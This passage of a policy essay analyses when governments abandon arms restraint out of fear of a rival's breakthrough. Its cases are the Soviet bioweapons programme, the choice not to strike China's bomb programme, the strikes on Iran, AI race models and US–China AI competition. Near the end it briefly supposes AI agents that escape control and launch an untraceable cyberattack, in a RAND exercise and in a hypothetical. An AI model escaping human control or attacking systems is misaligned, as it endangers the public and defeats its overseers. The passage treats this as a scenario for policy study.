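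The political leaders could not easily challenge such claims. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry, and the programme was so secret that very few people knew about it. The president would be in a similar position if her service's warnings came from the officers who ran the programme that the warnings justified, and she had no one else to ask.

Other facts also count against a mainly defensive explanation. Soviet aircraft could not deliver the weapons to the United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The weapons could still have deterred the United States by threatening its forces in Europe, but the programme was secret, and a weapon cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. The programme also continued for about twenty years while Soviet intelligence failed to find its supposed American counterpart.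 In 1990 and 1991 American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the Soviet programme, and he repeatedly denied that it existed.

The Soviet case is therefore mixed too, and is a less clear example than the American hydrogen bomb of a state giving up restraint to defend itself. Some officers and scientists probably feared a secret American programme. But the men who promoted the Soviet programme wanted it for their institutes and careers, and they found that appealing to fear of the United States was the best way to get it funded.

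### Why the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s, American leaders expected China to test an atomic bomb within a few years. No agreement barred China from doing so, and the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. For the United States, restraint meant not launching a preventive attack. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to show how seriously the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered such an attack.

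The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed Kennedy. In July 1963, during the test ban talks in Moscow, he had Averell Harriman find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that they were overestimating the danger. He expected China to have only a small force for many years, and using it would invite destruction by a vastly stronger one. An attack might miss important sites, and even a successful one would probably only delay the programme while making the United States look like the aggressor. In the formula's terms, he thought l was larger than L, meaning the United States would be worse off after attacking than after letting China have the bomb. If so, no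 warning, however certain, could justify an attack.

President Johnson's senior advisers, Bundy among them, met on 15 September 1964 and decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They did not rule out striking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for another reason, or acting with the Soviet Union. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was presenting himself as the more cautious candidate. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

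China was about to build a bomb, as feared. But American analysts had expected the first bomb to use plutonium, and it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium reactor might not have prevented the test.

Moscow later took up the idea that Khrushchev had ignored. After fighting broke out on the Soviet–Chinese border in 1969, Soviet officials began asking how others would react to a strike on China's atomic installations, according to a CIA memorandum quoted by Zilinskas. In April 1970 two senior officials told Americans that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, but Moscow did not attack China either.

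This case shows that leaders can be almost certain that a rival will make a breakthrough and still hold back, if they conclude that the new weapon will not be decisive. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument to Truman's advisers. In 1964 the argument came from inside the State Department, and the alternative to restraint was a war rather than a laboratory programme.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

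In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment and extensive inspections in an agreement with six powers. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons and requires inspections. In the spring of 2025 American and Iranian negotiators were discussing a new agreement.

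On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had taken new steps towards making a nuclear weapon and could produce one within a year, perhaps within months. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close. American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

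The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, provided evidence for both views. It had reported in May that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the level used in weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about nine bombs. The day before the Israeli attack, the agency's board found that Iran was breaching its obligations to cooperate with inspectors. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

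Much of the disagreement was about what counts as being close to a bomb. Iran could probably have produced the material for one within weeks. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer and required a decision that neither American intelligence nor the agency had seen Iran make. A government that fears it will not detect that decision in time may treat the ability to build a bomb as a threat in itself. By that standard, Israel had good reason for concern whether or not Netanyahu was right about the new steps.

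Israel also had an opportunity to attack at less risk than it had faced for years, and perhaps less than it would face later, because it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah during 2024. Its targets included missiles and military leaders as well as nuclear sites. This is another mixed case, because Israel had a preventive motive but also wanted to weaken Iran in other ways.

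The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear sites and also disrupted inspections. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, and the inspectors who had stayed through the fighting left the country. Iran and the agency agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the arrangement after the United Nations restored sanctions. The agency could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. American estimates of how far the strikes had set back the programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

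The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026, and Trump's stated aims now included Iran's missiles and government. The agency had still not been able to check the uranium stockpile. Before June 2025, a government worried about an Iranian bomb could consult measurements that inspectors took every few weeks. Afterwards it had to rely much more on its own spies and on satellite photographs, which make false alarms and missed warnings more likely.

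### How often fear leads to war

Four cases cannot show how common such decisions are, but the best-known count suggests that one kind, the decision to start a pre-emptive war, is very rare. A war is pre-emptive if it breaks out mainly because the attacker expects to be attacked very soon. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and found three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

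Reiter's explanation is that striking first hurts leaders politically, and that a crisis usually leaves them time to reach an accommodation. The finding is evidence that situations like that of Schelling's homeowner and burglar are uncommon in world politics. It also fits Soviet behaviour in 1983, when frightened leaders raised an alert and waited.

But the count is less useful for judging how dangerous fear is once leaders feel it. That requires dividing the three wars by the number of times leaders believed an attack was imminent. If there were ten such occasions, fear led to war in 30% of them, but if there were 300, the rate was only 1%. Nobody has a reliable list, because a scare that ends quietly may leave no trace outside secret archives.

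The count also leaves out most of what a frightened government can do. Reiter did not include preventive wars, so he would not count an attack like Israel's in 2025 unless Israel had expected an imminent Iranian attack. He would also not count Truman's order to build the hydrogen bomb or the Soviet violation of the biological weapons treaty, because neither was a war. For a president worried that her rival will break an arms agreement, these omissions matter more than the rarity of pre-emptive war.

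Secret cheating is especially hard to count because researchers know only about the programmes that were exposed. The Soviet biological programme employed people at dozens of sites, yet Western governments first got a detailed account of it when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. A smaller programme with no defectors might never be discovered. Even with defectors, interviews and a public admission by President Boris Yeltsin in 1992, historians cannot say for certain what the men who approved the Soviet programme's expansion believed about the United States.

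## What lowers the fear, and what raises it by accident

The president will break her treaty if a rival's breakthrough seems likely enough. How likely it must seem depends on how much worse off she would be if it came while she was still complying, and on what she would lose by defecting. Anyone who wants her to stay in the treaty, including a rival with nothing to hide, can try to change any of these three things, most obviously through more information about the rival, better defences or heavier penalties. All of these remedies can fail, and some can frighten one side while calming the other.

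### Whether it helps to know more about the rival

The alarm from her intelligence service raised the president's estimate to 17%, above her threshold of 14%, so without further evidence she will defect. If inspectors who never make mistakes could visit the rival first, they would find nothing in about five cases out of six, and she would keep the treaty. A president who has heard no alarm and puts the chance at 5% would keep the treaty even without an inspection, and in one case out of twenty the inspectors would give her a good reason to leave it.

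Governments may also behave differently once they know how a race stands. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At an enmity of 1, the team minds that as much as a disaster.

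The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the middle column, teams that know nothing take no risks, because cutting safety improves their chances too little to justify the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so disasters happen when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the lead is 1 or more, the leader takes no risk.

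The right-hand column describes a race in which rivals mind losing less and skimping on safety has more effect on who wins. In that race, it is safer for each team to know both teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race decisive if a small lead in score makes victory much more likely. Highly decisive races between bitter rivals are still more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, but less decisive races are safer. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that are close gain less by cutting corners. In the example they plot, this knowledge switches from raising the danger to lowering it at the level of decisiveness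 where a state scoring 0.1 higher than its rival would win about 65% of the time, and one scoring 0.5 higher about 95% of the time.

A close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe version, and the danger falls if it catches up. If the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. The three also found that making a technology safer may not reduce the danger, because states may respond by using versions they had thought too risky.

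Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical cases. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, and launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But its refusal of inspections made the United States suspicious, and the Americans stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it.

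None of these models includes the option to attack, sabotage or agree to stop, so they are better evidence about how carefully states will race than about whether inspection would save the president's treaty. But they do give her a reason to consider what an exchange of information would reveal before proposing one. If a few months' lead would decide the race, learning that the two programmes are level could make both governments more reckless.

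In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

### Why a state cannot easily prove that it has no programme

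Suppose the rival has no programme and invites inspectors who would find only half of all real ones. In the earlier example, 40 of every 230 alarms were true. If the inspectors find nothing, 20 of the remaining 210 alarms are true, which lowers the president's estimate to 9.5%. That is below her threshold of 14%, so even mediocre inspectors could save the treaty. With the larger stakes, her threshold is only 1.6%, and a clean report would bring her estimate below it only if the inspectors could find more than 92% of real programmes.

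Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, and then failed to persuade other governments that it had disarmed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls its position a "cheater's dilemma". To show that the weapons were gone, Iraq had to admit how much it had concealed, and each admission gave inspectors another reason to think it was concealing more. In 1995, after the official who had directed its weapons programmes defected, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, which mainly confirmed that its earlier declarations had been false.

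Iraq also had a reason to keep inspectors out of some places where it had no weapons. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not tell this obstruction from an attempt to hide weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think states seldom agree to limit arms because the monitoring needed to catch cheating can also make the monitored state vulnerable. With enough monitoring, they argue, states would not need to trust each other, because they would catch cheating at once. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. They may recruit spies or discover that the host's forces are weaker than they seemed. An agreement therefore has to allow enough access to satisfy the monitoring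 state without making the other state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

With the larger stakes, the president needs inspectors who would find more than 92% of programmes. Suppose inspectors confined to declared sites would find half, while inspectors free to go anywhere would find 95% but also learn where the rival hides its mobile missiles. The rival cannot safely offer the access she needs, even if it has no programme and wants to prove it.

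Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in the case of Iraq, between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Together, these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the interwar years, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

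Domestic politics can also prevent agreement on inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both figures were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. However, Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents have so much influence only because states usually refuse the access that would satisfy them.

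New technology could let inspectors see more of what they need and less of everything else. Daley considers an agreement under which states would declare any AI training run above a certain size. Chips could record how much computation they had done, using cryptography to keep the training method secret. But even a narrow record may reveal more than its owner intended. Someone who combined it with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements might work out a laboratory's schedule, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.

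A state that fears espionage may release less data, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's sceptics then demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Better analytical software could worsen both the doubt and the fear, because it helps to find secrets as well as violations. Daley proposes joint tests of what each monitoring system detects and what it leaks, before governments commit to positions. Scientists took two decades to do similar work for the nuclear test ban. Monitoring computation would also miss a laboratory that reached the breakthrough with a better algorithm and a permitted amount of computing.

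A treaty that lasts can provide some reassurance. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, argues that states comply only as long as others do, and that a treaty's record helps them judge whether others are complying. How much it helps depends on the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose the president thinks there is a 5% chance that her rival is cheating. If she would have a 20% chance of catching a cheat each year, ten quiet years should lower her estimate to about 0.6%. With a 1% chance each year, they should lower it only to about 4.5%. The Biological Weapons Convention had many quiet years while the Soviet Union was violating it.

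### Making a rival's lead survivable

A government can also prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough, as Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States in their Rideout strategy. They worry that governments will race recklessly if they expect the first state with general AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They draw partly on the Cold War, when some strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

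In the threshold formula, such preparations reduce L, the president's loss if she is still holding back. If they lowered it from 100 to 70 while l stayed at 40, defecting would reduce her loss by 30 instead of 60. Her threshold would rise from 14% to 25%, and the alarm that raised her estimate to 17% would no longer make her defect.

Beliefs about first-mover advantage seem to affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised on how the American government should respond to the development of general AI. Those who thought general AI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

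*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to think that being second may be less disastrous than many people fear. It argues that countries are competing over the long term for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles that harm well could make up for some of what it lost by developing the technology more slowly.

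But preparations calm the president only if they help her more when she is restrained than when she is racing. Better hospitals and a sturdier power grid might reduce the harm by 30 in both cases. L would then be 70 and l would be 10, so defecting would still save her 60 and her threshold would still be 14%. Her country would be safer, but she would be just as ready to break the treaty.

Preparations are also less likely to keep her in the treaty when more is at stake. With the larger stakes, defecting saves her 600, and halving that figure would raise her threshold only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Her starting estimate is 5%, so she would still defect without any alarm. To keep her in, the preparations would have to eliminate more than two thirds of the extra loss. That may be impossible against a weapon that really would disarm her country on the day it worked.

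Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. Both countries would be less vulnerable to a sudden bid for dominance if they dispersed and protected their computing facilities, and if neither fell far behind in AI. His other recommendations are better intelligence on AI progress and preparation across society for cyberattacks and other disasters.

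Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. He accepts that leaders might become much more dangerous if they came to believe in one decisive threshold, which is the belief his proposal most needs to withstand. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep developing AI, as do Frelinger and Mueller. Their proposals could make a race less dangerous, but a government that had agreed to stop would have to adapt them.

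### Promising not to use an advantage

The harm from a breakthrough also depends on what its owner does with it. If the president thought her rival was only 50% likely to use its weapon against her, defecting would save her an average of 30 instead of 60, and her threshold would again rise to 25%. With the larger stakes, she would stay in the treaty without an alarm only if she thought that chance was below about 32%.

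In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think it is far from clear that AI could give the United States such a large advantage. But a government that feared such an advantage might still start a preventive war.

Such a promise runs into the commitment problem, because other states might be unable to punish the United States for breaking its word once it had overwhelming power. American intentions could also change, because new leaders may take office or current leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

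A state often shows that it is sincere by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would refuse to make. Patell and Guest argue that this would not work here, because an aggressive United States would be willing to make the same sacrifice to look harmless. It would gain even more than a peaceful United States from avoiding a preventive attack, since it could go on to dominate its rivals.

A pledge would be more convincing if the United States still had something to lose after it gained the advantage. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But a country about to dominate the world might not care about losing the chips, or might seize them by force. A more speculative idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.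 Rivals would have to be sure that the limits could not be removed and that no other weapons existed.

Patell and Guest also describe milder measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave. They do not expect any one of these to be enough. But adversaries are unlikely to be certain that AI can confer such power, and that the United States is about to obtain it and would use it against them. A government with real doubts on these points may need only a little reassurance to stay below its threshold.

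### Why heavier penalties deter greed better than fear

The remaining quantity is the cost of defection. Suppose that the treaty imposes a penalty f on every state that defects, whatever its rival was doing. The alarm threshold then becomes

(c + f) / (c + L − l).

A penalty of 10 raises the president's threshold from 14% to 29%, so she would no longer defect after the alarm. With the larger stakes, the same penalty raises it only from 1.6% to 3.3%. The penalty would have to be about 96 to keep her from defecting after the alarm.

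As the payoff tables showed, a much smaller penalty can deter a greedy government, because the penalty only has to outweigh what that government would gain by breaking the agreement.

Penalties may also change how a frightened state defects. If the president withdraws openly, she is certain to be penalised. If she restarts her programme in secret and has a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty of 10 becomes an expected penalty of only 2. Her threshold for cheating is then 12/70, or just over 17%, and her estimate after the alarm is very slightly higher. A penalty that deters her from leaving openly could therefore still leave her willing to cheat, and a rival that discovered the secret programme would have more reason for fear than if she had given notice.

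Members can make the agreement more valuable to keep instead of punishing those who leave. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists agreements to share technology among the rewards that could persuade a state not to attack a rival's AI programme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since outsiders could lose access to profitable markets.

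The threat of lost sales might deter a company from breaking the agreement, but it would do little to deter a government that expected to lose its independence. The cartel would also struggle with a breakthrough in general-purpose AI, because a system that fully met the civilian standard might still be the one that rivals feared.

### Reassurance that alarms the other side

Some governments try to discourage a rival by boasting of a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret Khrushchev's missile claims this way. If Americans had believed they were hopelessly behind, they might have given up the race and accepted Soviet demands. But Khrushchev never demonstrated the force he claimed, and the United States responded by building more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. A boast without proof can make a rival think the danger is greater while leaving it enough hope to compete.

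Promises of good behaviour can also raise rivals' fears by accident. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that it was about to have such weapons. They see a similar danger in revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Defensive measures are also easy to misread, whether they are protected data centres or ordinary civil defence. RYAN treated evacuations and blood supplies as possible signs of war, so a Western government that stocked its hospitals and rehearsed evacuations to feel less afraid would have looked to Moscow as if it might be preparing to attack.

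Suppose hardening raises the president's threshold from 14% to 25%. Her rival's threshold is still 14%, and it takes the construction as a sign that she is preparing to defect. If its estimate rises from 10% to 20%, it will restart its own programme. Her intelligence service may then report, this time correctly, that a breakthrough is on the way. She could reduce that risk by explaining the construction in advance and letting the rival inspect it, but an inspector who can confirm that a bunker is defensive will also learn where it is and how thick its walls are.

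## Would reports of an AI breakthrough end restraint between the United States and China?

The United States and China have no binding limit on how capable an AI system either may build. Unlike the president in the earlier examples, who has a treaty to break, a government alarmed by reports of a breakthrough would have little restraint on development to abandon. As of December 2026, the two countries have made two smaller commitments. In September they agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, and in November they reached an understanding in Shenzhen on guardrails for AI and human control of military decisions.

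### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control at a White House summit on 24 September, while Donald Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After the two met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

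Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. An officer is involved in the decision whether they have three seconds or an hour to approve a computer's recommendation. Satellite photographs would not show how much time a country's procedures allow, and a software update could remove the officer altogether.

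The understanding limits how the two armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build more powerful systems. A system that could find and destroy a country's nuclear missiles would frighten that country just as much if a human controlled it.

A breakthrough scare could still strain the Shenzhen understanding. Rendall and colleagues note that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. A government that thought its rival could soon destroy its missiles without warning might want to be able to launch them with less human delay. Arranging this would break the understanding for defensive reasons, and the rival might not learn of it until a crisis.

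The safety channel should be easier to keep, because governments give up little by talking. But in a scare, each might suspect the other of using the talks to gather intelligence or to stall.

### Leaders who cite the rival

Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote both men and report that the Trump administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulating AI.

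These statements do not show whether the speakers mainly fear China or mainly want to stay ahead of it. One test would be to ask whether they would stop if China verifiably stopped too. A leader who feared only a Chinese breakthrough would say yes, but one who wanted what Trump's administration has called "global AI dominance" would not.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, adds that Beijing sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

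If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead, so Chinese officials have reason to distrust an American proposal to stop. American officials have a similar reason to distrust Xi's call for safeguards, because rules that slowed the leading companies would help China catch up. Either proposal could be sincere and still look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic warn about. According to Thorbecke, a Chinese safety framework states that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on loss of control. Its main readers are Party officials,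 so the article is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a summit speech, although foreign governments read *Qiushi* too.

In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a mutual pause becomes stable once both states are afraid enough of losing control. But Xu's remark suggests that someone can take this danger seriously and still want Chinese companies to go faster for now, if they think the danger begins with systems more advanced than China's.

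### How close the two countries are

The best AI models that anyone can download, known as open-weight models, are Chinese. The best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers and sell access to, are American. Researchers therefore often estimate the gap between the countries by comparing the two kinds.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

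The difference in computing capacity looks much larger. In November, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares two sites, so it does not give the ratio between the countries.

Each measure can frighten both governments, for different reasons.

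| Measure | Estimate | What Washington may fear | What Beijing may fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | About 3 months | China draws level with its next model | A small lead becomes decisive |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | China soon gains the same hacking tools | The United States uses its tools first |
| Largest data centres (Epoch AI) | About 7% | China makes up the difference with better algorithms | The United States pulls away |

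The gap in capability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same, and Beijing would fear this change most. Suppose the leading country's research becomes three times as fast once AI systems can do most of it, and the other country reaches the same point three months later. In those three months, the leader makes nine months of progress at the old pace. The other country is still three months behind, but the gap in what their systems can do has tripled.

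These estimates don't cover models that companies have built but not released, which are the ones an intelligence service would worry about. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same models and disagree about which country was ahead.

American analysts can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese analysts can't do this with the best American models. Delaney nevertheless expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that American companies are secure enough to prevent China from following their internal projects. If Delaney is right, China may know more about unreleased American work than the public comparisons suggest. A Chinese company that stopped publishing its best models could still surprise the United States.

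### How Americans reacted in RAND's exercises

Predd and colleagues ran a RAND role-playing exercise called Two Moonshots six times to study how American officials might respond to such a surprise. Participants advised an imaginary American president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, they received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve general AI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, claiming that it had already achieved general AI.

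Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy regulations to remove the bottlenecks holding American companies back. They also identified ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Many of their other proposals were for gathering information. They wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims, follow AI progress at home and abroad, and work with the companies under an agreed framework.

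Their beliefs about the technology affected whether they favoured a race or an accord:

- **The worst danger.** Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China.
- **The value of being first.** Participants who expected a large advantage from being first were readier to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China.
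- **The time available.** How urgently participants wanted to act depended partly on what they took "AGI" to mean.

In the threshold formula, these are mostly disagreements about L, the loss from being caught restrained, and l, the loss that remains after speeding up. Two advisers could agree that the Chinese programme was real and still give the president opposite advice, and better intelligence about the programme would not have settled their argument.

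Two Moonshots does not separate fear from ambition as motives, because the second turn gave the United States both a threat and an opportunity. Simunovic and colleagues separated them in their button experiment by adding a version in which one player had nothing to fear. RAND could do something similar by giving some groups a scenario with the American company's claim but no Chinese programme.

The exercise had nobody playing China, so it could not show how Beijing would respond if Washington relaxed energy rules and gave AI companies access to classified files.

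Other features of the format also limit what it can show. Each exercise in the series has 10 to 16 participants, lasts two hours and requires no preparation (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Participants assigned a post represent its interests but do not have to act as its real holder would. RAND's researchers intend to judge which policies are best only after many more runs. Rich Girven of RAND, reporting on 52 runs of nine scenarios, describes the aim as preparedness and not prediction.

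Real advisers would have more than two hours, face rival agencies pressing their own views, and be answerable for the result. The exercises are better at showing what informed people would want to know than at predicting what a government would do.

The Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times, began with a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. Participants preferred widely different and sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack.

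A breakthrough that went wrong might first look to the rival like an attack from an unknown source. If a Chinese system had escaped and Beijing could quickly say so through the safety channel, American officials would at least have an explanation other than a Chinese attack, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Kreps and colleagues consider whether general AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more people. In the second case, the United States and China would share some enemies, and a breakthrough in either country would give them more to discuss.

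### A game in which the rival can respond

In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, other people control the rival. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical game has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States.

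The companies usually ended up racing. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such a government would probably feel justified in doing so if no treaty protected other states' autonomy once the technology existed.

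The game includes the interaction that Two Moonshots leaves out, but its players know from the start that transformative AI is possible. Real leaders might not believe a report that it was near. Players also suffer no real harm if they start a nuclear war. Both differences probably make attacks more common in the game than they would be in reality. Still, the facilitators' observations show that people who accept the premise can decide on their own that an attack is reasonable.

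### Whether the case for racing is also a case for attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by argument. They start from the common case for an American race to superintelligence. This case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their survival first. On these assumptions, the Chinese government would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited.

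Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and each undermines the case for racing:

- **China does not understand what superintelligence could do.** Then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **China does not know how far the American project has got.** A project of that size would be very hard to hide.
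- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** Then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

The possibility of theft creates a similar difficulty. Racing gains the United States little if Chinese spies can copy American results, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The third condition is relevant to an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 recommended racing partly because a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", including time for safety work at the critical moment. By Raschka's estimate, that time would now be about three months. Rendall and colleagues also question whether an American government would use its lead for safety work, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

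Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to people who already hold its two assumptions, and they do not argue that those assumptions are true. A government might hold a weaker view, wanting a general lead in technology without believing that the loser becomes helpless after a certain moment. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence.

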